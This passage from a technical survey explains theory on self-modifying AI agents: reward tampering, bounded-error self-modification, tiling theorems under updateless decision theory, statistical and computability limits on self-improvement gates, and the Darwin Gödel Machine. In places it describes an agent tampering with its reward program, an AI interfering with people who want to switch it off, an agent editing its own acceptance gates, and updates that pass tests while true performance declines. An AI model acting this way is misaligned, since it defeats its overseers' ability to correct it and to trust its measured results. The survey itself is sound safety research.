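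The theorem also doesn't rule out a chess program tampering with the board display to make every game look like a win. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat this as a separate problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can alter the program that calculates its reward, or it can feed that program false information. Judging the future by the current reward function addresses the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy.

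### Errors that stay limited

No real agent always finds the best action or has a perfect model of the world. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the 2016 model but gave the agent four kinds of imperfection. In the table, ε is the size of the error, and the loss is the expected utility the agent misses from step t onwards, measured by the correct standard.

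| Imperfection | Definition | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | At the start, the agent's policy is worth at most ε less than the best one | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but never more than 1/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong values | Its utility at each step is off by at most ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong model | Its probability for any set of next percepts is off by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
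| Wrong discounting | It uses γ when the correct factor is a larger number, γ* | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k is the number of steps in which γ halves the weight of a reward |

Only the first limit depends on t. An agent with any of the other three imperfections still chooses perfectly by its own mistaken standard, so the 2016 theorem applies to it. Every later policy is optimal by that same standard, and being able to self-modify adds nothing to the possible loss. Tětek and colleagues rely on this step in their proofs for all three cases.

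A limited loss can still be large. With γ at 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. An agent whose values are off by 0.01 at each step can lose at most 2, because it may overrate its own plan by up to 1 and underrate the best plan by up to 1.

An error of the same size in its model of the world can do much more damage. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. Careful use never breaks it, and careless use has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that estimates both risks at 1% is off by only one percentage point on each, but it expects the same reward from careful and careless use. If it uses the machine carelessly, it gets a total reward of about 33 on average instead of 100.

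Impatience can be even worse. An agent with a γ of 0.9 gives the first seven steps slightly more than half of the total weight, so it prefers seven steps of perfect success followed by permanent failure to seven steps of failure followed by permanent success. If the correct factor is 0.99, the first option is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

An agent with a fixed program would lose just as much in these examples, since they don't involve self-modification. Tětek and colleagues also calculated the average losses when errors in values or in the model are random rather than as harmful as possible. These averages were smaller than the worst-case losses only by constant factors.

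### An error that compounds

Suboptimal choice is different because it also affects which successor an agent chooses. A perfect agent rejects the flawed successor in the proof above because accepting it would mean a loss of 0.045 units. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.1 can accept that successor, which may then choose a worse one.

An agent planning at step 1 with discount factor γ counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. If the agent keeps its loss, as measured at step 1, within ε, then δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest loss possible.

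Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent can come close to this limit. Their example has two actions, a good one that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0, and every policy specifies a different policy as its successor. Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible total of 10. The first 44 policies take the good action, and all the later ones take the bad action. At the start, this plan is worth about 9.9, which is within the permitted error.

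| Step | Limit on the expected later loss | Loss in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| 41 | 6.77 | 6.56 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

The agent starts out 99% as good as a perfect agent and knows exactly how its world works, but at step 45 it becomes useless and stays that way. With a γ of 0.99 and the same 1% error, this happens after 459 steps.

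The limit also applies only on average, so an agent could concentrate most of the permitted loss on one unlikely event. For example, it could name a successor that fails forever if the first percept is a particular one with a probability of 1%, and works well otherwise. The expected loss at the start is about 0.09, which is within the permitted 0.1. If that percept occurs, the agent loses everything from step 2.

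### How much the worst case shows

Whether this deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care ten times less about what happens 22 steps from now, they have lost very little. If they care about the long run and added discounting only to make planning easier, the collapse is a disaster, but it has little weight in the agent's calculations. In 2021 workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Tětek and colleagues called exponential discounting "the culprit". Setting γ to 1 in their formula suggests that an agent with a fixed end date and no discounting would keep its later losses within ε. They left that case for future work.

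The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves depends on an assumption. A single fixed policy could also take the good action 44 times and the bad one ever after, with the same results. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent without self-modification stays within ε of the best policy at every step, not just at the start. That is reasonable for a program that runs the same fairly good planning method each time it acts. A self-modifying agent may stop meeting this condition because it can discard the planning method.

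Tětek and colleagues built the failing agent to reach the limit, and they do not claim that every agent with small errors would do so badly. They have no average case for suboptimal choice like those for wrong values and wrong models. Real errors may sometimes cancel out, people may step in to correct the agent, and few programs can rewrite themselves completely at every step. It might also help if the agent knew its choices were unreliable and became reluctant to rewrite itself, but its reasoning about this unreliability would be subject to the same errors.

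### What an almost perfect agent needs

The later work relied on the 2016 paper for an exact model to weaken and a theorem to apply to the three limited errors. If ε is 0, the later result limits the loss to 0 at every step, which gives the 2016 theorem with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that their version holds only "almost surely", meaning that exceptions have zero probability, and that this is unavoidable. The correction seems to make no difference in the original model, where every percept has a positive probability.

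An almost perfect agent almost keeps its goal over any fixed number of steps, as the 2016 theorem would suggest, because the possible loss shrinks to zero as ε does. But for a fixed error, however small, this no longer holds if the agent runs for long enough, and better decisions delay the failure surprisingly little. In the example with γ at 0.9, making the agent's choices a thousand times more accurate delays the collapse from step 45 to step 111.

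The toy result therefore extends, with a small correction, to an agent with slightly wrong values, but extending it to an agent that chooses slightly badly requires a further theorem. A proof that every successor is nearly optimal at the time it acts, and not merely as seen from the first step, would be enough. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) approaches stability differently, through the contraction mapping theorem. If a rule for rewriting always brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, such as one half, repeated rewriting settles at a single end point. Errors would shrink under such a rule instead of growing by a factor of 1/γ at each step, but a designer would first have to show that the agent's way of rewriting itself has this property.

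## Tiling theorems for expected-utility agents, 2024 to 2026

The perfect agent that Everitt and colleagues studied keeps its goal, but can work out its whole policy in advance, so it never has to trust a decision it has not made yet. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues looked for a similar result for expected-utility maximisers that have not finished thinking. They started with abstract rationality, which they call "the easiest place", and hope to make the theorems more realistic later. Their agents act on probabilities instead of proofs, which avoids the Löbian obstacle.

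The theorems treat an agent as a series of moments, one for each decision. One moment trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the first would not prefer to do so. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones. So far the theorems cover only an agent's trust in itself, but the same definition can apply to two separate agents. For example, a person may have to decide whether to rely on an AI system, or an AI system may be able to interfere with people who want to switch it off.

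### Choosing as if in advance

Many theories of rational choice sometimes advise an agent to rewrite itself. One case where this happens is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A being that can perfectly predict the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads.

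Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while an agent that would refuse can expect $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that takes the result into account will refuse, so before the toss it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays, which means its way of making decisions does not tile.

Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. It calculates expected utility with its original probabilities, even after making an observation. It therefore pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself first. Demski and colleagues defend this choice, which may look irrational because the agent gets nothing for its money. They argue that a theory is inconsistent, in a sense, if it recommends switching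 to a different theory.

Dai proposed two versions:

UDT 1.0: at observation o, take the action a with the highest E(u | my action at o is a)

UDT 1.1: follow the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π)

E(u | …) is the expected utility, under the agent's original probabilities, given that the statement after the bar is true. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, while UDT 1.1 chooses the actions for all possible observations together. An observation includes everything the agent remembers.

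### The red and green buttons

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to press again. On both turns, the agent knows that two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mismatch pays nothing.

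Let r be the probability the agent assigns to its other self pressing red, and assume its own choice does not affect this estimate. Pressing red is then worth 5r dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r) dollars. Red is worth more when 5r > 10 − 10r, or r > 2/3.

| Probability that the other self presses red | Value of red | Value of green | UDT 1.0 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $5.00 | Green |
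| 2/3 | $3.33 | $3.33 | Either |
| 80% | $4.00 | $2.00 | Red |

If the agent thinks it is 80% likely to press red on each turn, it presses red twice and gets $5. On each turn, it was right about what it would do on the other, so it has no reason to change its predictions. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing all four possible policies and choosing to press green twice.

The problem arises only because the agent can tell the turns apart. If the turns looked identical, a single choice would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would also pick green.

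UDT 1.1 needs much more computation than UDT 1.0. With two buttons and 20 distinguishable turns, UDT 1.1 has to compare 2²⁰ policies, about a million, while UDT 1.0 evaluates only 40 actions.

### A theorem without any real trust

To prove results about self-modification, Demski and colleagues define a self-modifying action in their model as one that fixes what the agent will do at one or more other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same to outside observers but does not modify the agent. For example, if a robot can change its own circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to do so.

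Suppose the agent in the button example can press green on its first turn and also rewire itself to press green on its second. The look-alike of this action is to press green and only pretend to rewire. Demski and colleagues define the effective policy as the result of replacing every self-modification with its look-alike and then filling in the actions that the self-modification would have fixed. In this example, the effective policy is to press green and pretend to rewire, then press green again.

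The model assumes that every modification is certain to work. It also excludes endless loops of modifications and conflicts in which the result depends on the order of the modifications.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only one further assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Every tiling theorem seems to need an assumption like this, since an environment could otherwise punish agents that tile.

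Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because there is always an equally good policy without self-modification. Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which contains no self-modification and is therefore its own effective policy. Since the two policies have the same effective policy, they are equally good by Policy Fairness.

Demski and colleagues found this "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 chooses every action in one calculation, so the agent never has to trust its other decisions. No capable agent could realistically plan for every situation this way, and the theorem does not meet the Vingean principle.

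### A theorem that nearly assumes its conclusion

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses each action while still unsure about the others. But the button example shows that it cannot always trust itself. If it gives its other self an 80% chance of pressing red, its best choice without rewiring itself is worth $4. It would rather rewire itself to press green both times, which is worth $10.

An agent can choose the right button without trusting itself to do so. An agent that assigns a 50% chance to pressing red still presses green, but expects only $5 from the choice. It would also prefer to rewire itself, because that would remove any doubt that it will press green.

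Demski and colleagues excluded such cases with a second assumption, Policy Coordination. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy, judged separately, also seems at least as good as the agent's own action at the same point. The agent with the 80% estimate violates this because two greens are better overall, but each green seems worse than red.

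Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it takes such an action at some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is just as good overall as the policy that self-modifies. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective policy takes at that observation must then seem at least as good as the self-modifying one. That action modifies nothing, so the agent did not strictly prefer to modify itself.

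The agent in this proof trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that the agent has no problems coordinating with itself. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and say it does not explain how an agent could come to trust its own decisions.

Problems of this kind can persist even when an agent acts sensibly at every moment and correctly predicts its choices at other moments. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who stays up late because he does not believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early. The paper also gives a formal version, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. An agent gets 1 a day from its usual option and could get 2 a day from a better one, but it expects that after trying the better one it would switch forever to a third option that yields 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying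 with the usual option is worth 10 and trying the better one is worth 2. The agent therefore never tries the better option, although choosing it every day would be worth 20.

This trap depends on a threat that the agent's later selves might not carry out. If the agent tried the better option once, they would have little reason to punish themselves for it.

### A proof in which the agent reasons about itself

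The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* drops Policy Coordination and replaces Policy Fairness with a more detailed version. Its five assumptions all concern an agent that has to act at two different observations.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action fixes exactly one action, at a different observation, and the action it fixes is not self-modifying |
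| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its look-alike combined with the action it would have fixed |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent knows only that its other action will be the one from the best pair, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair would bring |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best action at the other observation, judged separately, is also the one from the best pair |
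| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know which action that is |

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof compares a self-modifying action with the best ordinary one in five steps:

1. The self-modifying action is worth the same as its look-alike combined with the action it would have fixed, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
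2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of actions, where the action taken now is an ordinary one.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the other action will be "the one from the best pair". This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. By Action Coordination, "the one from the best pair" can be replaced with "the one that is best when judged separately".
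5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will take the action that is best when judged separately. This information therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

In the button example, the self-modifying action and the best pair of presses are each worth $10. For the agent that gives red an 80% chance, the proof fails at step 4, where the value drops from $10 to $4. This happens because the best second press judged separately is red, while the best pair is two greens.

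This theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. The agent needs to know only the rule it will use to decide later, not what it will decide. It trusts its later decision because it expects that rule to work well, which is closer to what the tiling problem requires.

Demski and colleagues also tried a stricter form of Action Coordination, which requires that learning the other action never change which action is best. The button example violates this even if the agent expects to press green both times, because learning that its other self pressed red would make red the better choice. They preferred the five-assumption version above.

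That version still has two serious weaknesses. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to know how valuable its later choice will be, or to overestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it, and admit that the requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also needs an agent that can calculate what it will expect. Christiano's probabilistic logic could handle this, but nobody can run it.

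They thought Limited Self-Modification could be weakened considerably, but not dropped for agents that learn. If a modification affects infinitely many later actions, an agent can't learn all the modification's consequences from a finite amount of experience.

The theorem also allows ties, so an agent might still rewrite itself if it expected to lose nothing. "Best" means best by the agent's original probabilities, so the theorem, like the 2016 result about goals, would apply even to an agent whose original beliefs were badly wrong.

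### Agents that have not finished thinking

Relying on original beliefs is a particular problem for an agent with limited computing power. A logical inductor can start with almost any prices, because it has not yet done much computation. If a UDT agent always acted on those prices, its decisions would be nearly arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want the agent to learn from further computation unless it has a good reason not to.

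They illustrate the idea by changing the counterfactual mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first watches some practice tosses. Suppose that, after tails, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing these same practice tosses. If the probability of heads is p, being willing to pay costs 10p dollars on average and earns 100(1 − p) dollars on average. The agent should pay if p is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. In this case UDT 1.1 uses the evidence just as an ordinary agent would.

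If the predictor averages over every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays regardless of what those tosses show. This is because heads and tails are equally likely before any toss, and being willing to pay in more cases raises the agent's chance of getting the $100. The agent therefore ignores the evidence only when the predictor's method gives it a reason to.

This is hard to apply to thinking, because an agent can change its mind without observing anything new. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, but a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements at any time. A statement describing all those prices would be far longer than any statement that has one, so it would have no price itself.

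In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed assigning probabilities to these long statements so that every change of mind counts as an ordinary update on new information. But an agent can follow Eisenstat's rules while being certain that the prices will never change. Since the prices do change, Demski and colleagues concluded that the rules were incomplete. They conjectured that some further consistency conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem. For example, the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general statement should also believe each instance of it. Even then, they expected the result to be "woefully unrealistic".

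### Replacing certainty with learning

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the assumption that the agent already knows what its later choice will be worth. It is unsigned and undated but cites work from September 2025. It appears on the personal website of Ed (no surname given), a mathematics doctoral student who also works on AI alignment and quantitative finance and is presumably the author.

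The manuscript first allows the agent to be wrong by a small amount, ε, at the step that uses Faith in Joint Argmax. The remaining steps do not magnify this error, so a self-modifying action can seem better than the best ordinary one by at most ε. Errors in the other steps add to this limit, so errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 give a total of at most 0.04.

This looks much better than the result of Tětek and colleagues because Limited Self-Modification rules out what made the error grow there. In their setting, each flawed policy could choose a worse successor. Under Limited Self-Modification, a modification may fix only one action and may not lead to another modification.

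The next part of the manuscript shows how errors could shrink with experience. It uses a learning method that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2023. The agent faces the same pair of decisions in every round and considers hypotheses that each specify a pair of actions and the reward they should earn. It cannot keep expecting less reward than it could reliably get by following one of the hypotheses, and in the long run its average reward is at least what it expects. Its average reward therefore approaches that of the best pair.

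The guarantee covers only the average loss over all rounds, which can approach zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. An agent that lost one unit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have an average loss of 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. If one of those mistakes is accepting an irreversible rewrite, a low average loss over the other rounds does not help.

The rest of the proof requires that the agent's probabilities be accurate on average and that the rewards it sees average out to their true values. The manuscript argues that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient in its main case. It also offers three sets of assumptions about the decisions, all of which include Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness.

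| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees on average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | What the agent does at one observation reveals nothing about what it does at the other; one ordinary action is best whatever the other action is; the truly best action is not a self-modification | No preference for self-modification |
| A dominant action | The action the agent actually takes is an ordinary one and is best whatever the other action is | No preference for self-modification, but perhaps not the best possible result |
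| Exploration | The agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often but less and less frequently; the average reward for each pair stays the same | No preference for self-modification, and the best possible result |

The manuscript shows why independence matters with an example in which an action that is always better can seem worse. Suppose action X has utility 0.9 if the other action is A and 0.2 if it is B, while action Y has utility 0.8 if it is A and 0.1 if it is B. X is better in both cases. But if the agent expects B whenever it takes X, and A whenever it takes Y, it values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8, so it takes Y.

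Assuming that the truly best action is not a self-modification comes close to assuming the conclusion. The proof then mainly has to show that the agent's estimates approach the true values. The red and green buttons also violate the assumptions of the two approaches that don't use exploration, because the best button to press depends on what the other self does.

Exploration covers the button case, since the agent would eventually try two greens and find that they pay $10. It can also learn the value of a risky rewrite without carrying it out, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets it try the look-alike and the fixed action instead. However, this agent chooses both actions together from one table of estimates, as UDT 1.1 does, so it hardly has to trust one decision when making the other. The approach also requires endless repetition under stable conditions, so an agent could not learn this way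 in Hutter's heaven and hell example, where the first action determines everything that follows.

The manuscript's conclusion overstates the result when it says that the case of independent decisions "closes the task of weakening omniscience completely", because the proofs rely on the further consistency conditions that Demski and colleagues had only conjectured would be enough. The proofs also use a single set of beliefs to evaluate both the modified and the unmodified agent. The manuscript leaves open what happens when a successor has its own beliefs, as most successors would.

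### The state of tiling research

In 2024, Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of nobody else from earlier tiling research who still worked on it. He thought this was partly because people expected advanced AI soon and tiling results were still very theoretical. He was optimistic about improving the results, but saw "a long way to go" before they could yield practical advice that was not already obvious. He could imagine people learning little about when to trust an AI even from a full solution for agents with limited computing power, because the solution would probably assume exactly specified values for the AI.

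Demski found the Löbian approach's solutions suspicious, and he gave two other main reasons for leaving it. He considered maximising expected value a better description of how agents behave. He also thought it was better to prove that a whole system has certain properties, and that those properties tile, than to prove every action safe. Researchers could then check what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents.

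The reader who had asked about this agreed that probabilistic guarantees would make some results easier to obtain, but was more interested in systems whose basic learning algorithm never changes. Demski asked how anyone could be confident that such a system would not find a way to improve itself fully, since an algorithm nobody understands may contain smaller agents with their own views on self-improvement. The reader replied that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would show that the smaller agents were too limited to act on their views. Demski and the reader did not settle the point.

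Another reader suggested a toy case that could run on a computer. A researcher would slightly damage the code of a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly, leaving its goal unchanged, and let the program modify itself. It should repair the damage, and the researcher could then increase the amount of damage. This would be a useful test of whether a program can recognise an improvement. But the program could check every possible game, as the parent could in the small register world, so the test would not involve trust.

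In January 2026, Demski reported some progress in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*. Four people, including Hsia and Rapoport, had joined the project in spring 2025, and he had published a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he called an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems put self-modifying actions in a separate class and assume that they always work. In *Communication & Trust*, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. This is more realistic for accidental damage, such as the Mars rover's collision with a rock.

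Demski's priorities have since changed. An undated page for prospective students, *Abram Demski*, describes an agent trusting itself as "the simpler (already difficult) case" and the place to start. On another version of the page, he writes that he has "de-prioritized" perfecting decision theory in order to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. He now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and asks when one should trust the other. Both inductors update on what they learn, so this model no longer uses the updateless reasoning behind the 2025 theorems.

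AI systems have begun to help with this work. *What comes with cheap math?*, a 2026 post about a project that uses logical induction in the same two ways, describes Claude 4.8 as "over some sort of tipping point" for making steady progress. Faster proofs may help researchers explore more versions of a theorem, but researchers still have to decide which assumptions are worth making.

None of these theorems yet covers current systems that use language models to improve themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (October 2026), a survey, points out that such a system may revise the mechanism that chooses its successors, so researchers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old one. It lists as an open question whether the requirements in the tiling papers would persist over a long series of such revisions.

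## Finite data, finite tests and systems that run, 2025 to 2026

The tiling theorems of 2025 concern agents that can calculate what to expect from each action. A working agent has to estimate this from a limited number of examples and judge a new version of itself with a check that eventually finishes. Two recent papers each add one of these limits to the theory. Programmers have also built agents that rewrite their own code, so researchers can now compare some predictions from toy cases with how these agents behave.

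### Learning from a limited number of examples

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask whether an agent that changes how it learns can still learn afterwards. Their agent learns to label examples, as a spam filter does, by picking a rule from a set of possible rules. It can also rewrite itself to enlarge that set.

The answer depends on the capacity of the set of rules, which theorists often measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the examples are points on a line, and each rule is a curve that marks a point plus where the curve is above zero and minus where it is below. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so straight lines can mark two points in all four ways but cannot mark three points plus, minus, plus. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. Polynomials of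 degree d cross zero at most d times and have a VC dimension of d + 1.

Polynomials of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 examples, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect match is no evidence of a real pattern. But raising the degree never makes the best match worse, because the larger set of polynomials contains the smaller one. A utility function based on the match therefore never penalizes a higher degree.

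The main theorem concerns the combined set of all the rules from all the sets that the agent could reach by rewriting itself. If this combined set has a finite VC dimension, the agent keeps a guarantee that, for any accuracy and confidence the designer asks for, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever source produces them. If the VC dimension is infinite, no such number exists. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a single source that doesn't change.

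Limiting each set separately is not enough. A set with one rule has a capacity of 0, but an agent that can move freely between such sets can reach every rule, and the combined set has unlimited capacity.

Like a Gödel machine, the agent in this model makes a change only after proving that the change raises its utility, but it considers only the immediate gain. The proof covers its utility on the evidence it already has, which does not guarantee that it will do well on new examples.

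An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. If it prefers simpler rules, it can learn from a family of rules with no upper limit on capacity, but the number of examples it needs then depends on the pattern, so nobody can fix the number in advance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Their proof that some agents will exceed every limit assumes a utility function that rewards capacity itself, which few designers would include on purpose. Without that reward, an agent that can keep enlarging its set of rules may exceed every limit, but the theorem does not show that it will.

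Low capacity is not enough for learning if a rewrite takes away the memory that learning requires. In one of their examples, the agent has to learn a cut-off k, where every whole number from k upwards gets one label and every smaller number gets the other. This task has a VC dimension of only 1. But if the agent moves itself to a machine with a fixed number of memory states, two sets of examples with different cut-offs can leave it in the same state, and it will then get one of the cut-offs wrong.

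### Two gates for accepting a change

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule that keeps the agent on the safe side of the boundary. The agent tests each new version on validation examples, which it did not learn from, and makes the change only if both of these conditions hold:

measured error of the new version ≤ measured error of the old version − (2ε + τ)

every rule available to the new version belongs to a set, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K

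Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the fixed set, and τ is a safety margin. The measured error could be too low by ε for the new version and too high by ε for the old one, so up to 2ε of any apparent improvement could be luck. With high probability, every change that passes both gates lowers the true error by at least τ.

The size of ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is how much risk of being misled the designer will accept. The table uses a δ of 1% and a τ of one percentage point, and leaves out a constant factor in the formula.

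| Validation examples | Required drop in measured error if K = 5 | Required drop if K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 points | 48 points |
| 10,000 | 7 points | 16 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points |

Since the formula covers every rule in the fixed set at once, the agent can reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes. This no longer holds if anyone chooses the set, the limit K or the margins after looking at the validation results.

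The rule also limits how many changes an agent can make. If τ is one percentage point, an agent that starts with an error of 30% and could at best reach 10% can make no more than 20 changes. A chain of a million rewrites, the kind that worried Yudkowsky, would need a τ of one in a million or less, and a huge number of validation examples to detect such small gains.

All of this fails if the agent can edit the gates. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that either the agent must be unable to edit them, or every permitted edit must preserve the cap on capacity. The second option is a tiling requirement, since an agent that respects the cap must build only successors that respect it. They do not claim to have solved this problem.

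### Why no automatic check is perfect

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) allow the agent unlimited data and study the check itself. They model the agent as a program and the check as a second program, the gate, which reads the code of the present agent and of a proposed replacement, then accepts or rejects the replacement. The gate must always finish, and ideally it would accept a replacement exactly when it is better than the present agent.

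No gate can do both for all programs. To prove this, they use a very simple score: a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let the present agent, p, be a program that outputs 0. The proposed replacement, q, works like this:

1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate answers yes, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate answers no, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from 1938, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. Moser and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

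Several obvious repairs fail. If the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, the program that generates the list can contain the same trick. Random choices don't help, because a program could follow every possible sequence of coin tosses and work out which answer is more likely. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder for a proposer to write, but q still exists, and a proposer that sees enough of the gate's answers can learn to predict them.

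Moser and colleagues say that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Steinhardt's 2013 reply therefore still applies: an agent can choose successors that are easy to verify, so its gate never has to judge every program. The theorem also does not cover gates that consult a person.

A gate can easily have one of the two properties. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad replacement. A more useful gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a replacement only with a valid proof that it is better. Such a gate makes no false approvals if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving an improvement under the simple score requires proving that the old program will never output 1, sometimes because that program runs forever. A computer can list every improvement that has a proof, but not every improvement. If the proofs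 missed only finitely many, adding those to the list would complete it, which is impossible.

### Tests that finish, and what they miss

The impossibility result no longer applies once the tests have limits. Suppose the gate considers at most B proposals and runs each for at most T steps, and a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within that time. The gate can then try the proposals in turn and return the first one that scores higher than the present agent. It therefore returns only improvements, and it always finds one if the proposals include one.

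The trick behind q no longer works because q has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0 before it can react to the result. The limits can be as large as the designer likes, provided the gate can calculate them before it starts. The obstacle therefore came from letting programs run for an unlimited time, which no real test allows.

With limits, the guarantee covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues give a chain of programs in which every update raises the test score and lowers the true score. The version below has 10 tasks. A slow answer is a correct one that arrives just after the time limit.

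| Update | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another one wrong. The gate approves all five updates, which leave the agent able to do half of what it could do at the start. No program in the chain refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate. The time limit hides the agent's decline, as discounting did in the example by Tětek and colleagues.

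A tester can catch this decline by occasionally allowing more time, since the slow answers then count. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly quality could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these longer tests. The example shows that a system can pass a long series of tests while steadily getting worse, though not that such declines are common. This possibility matters for the systems that programmers have actually built.

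### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. For most changes to an AI system, they considered it impossible in practice to prove that the change is useful. A new testing tool, for instance, may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

Their system starts with one agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model never changes, only the code around it. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

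1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

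Keeping weaker agents costs little and sometimes pays off, because a change that is useless at first may make a later one possible.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems to fix in existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The agents added several features, including better editing tools and a way to review their own proposed solutions. The absolute scores depend partly on the models available at the time, so the gain with an unchanged model is more informative.

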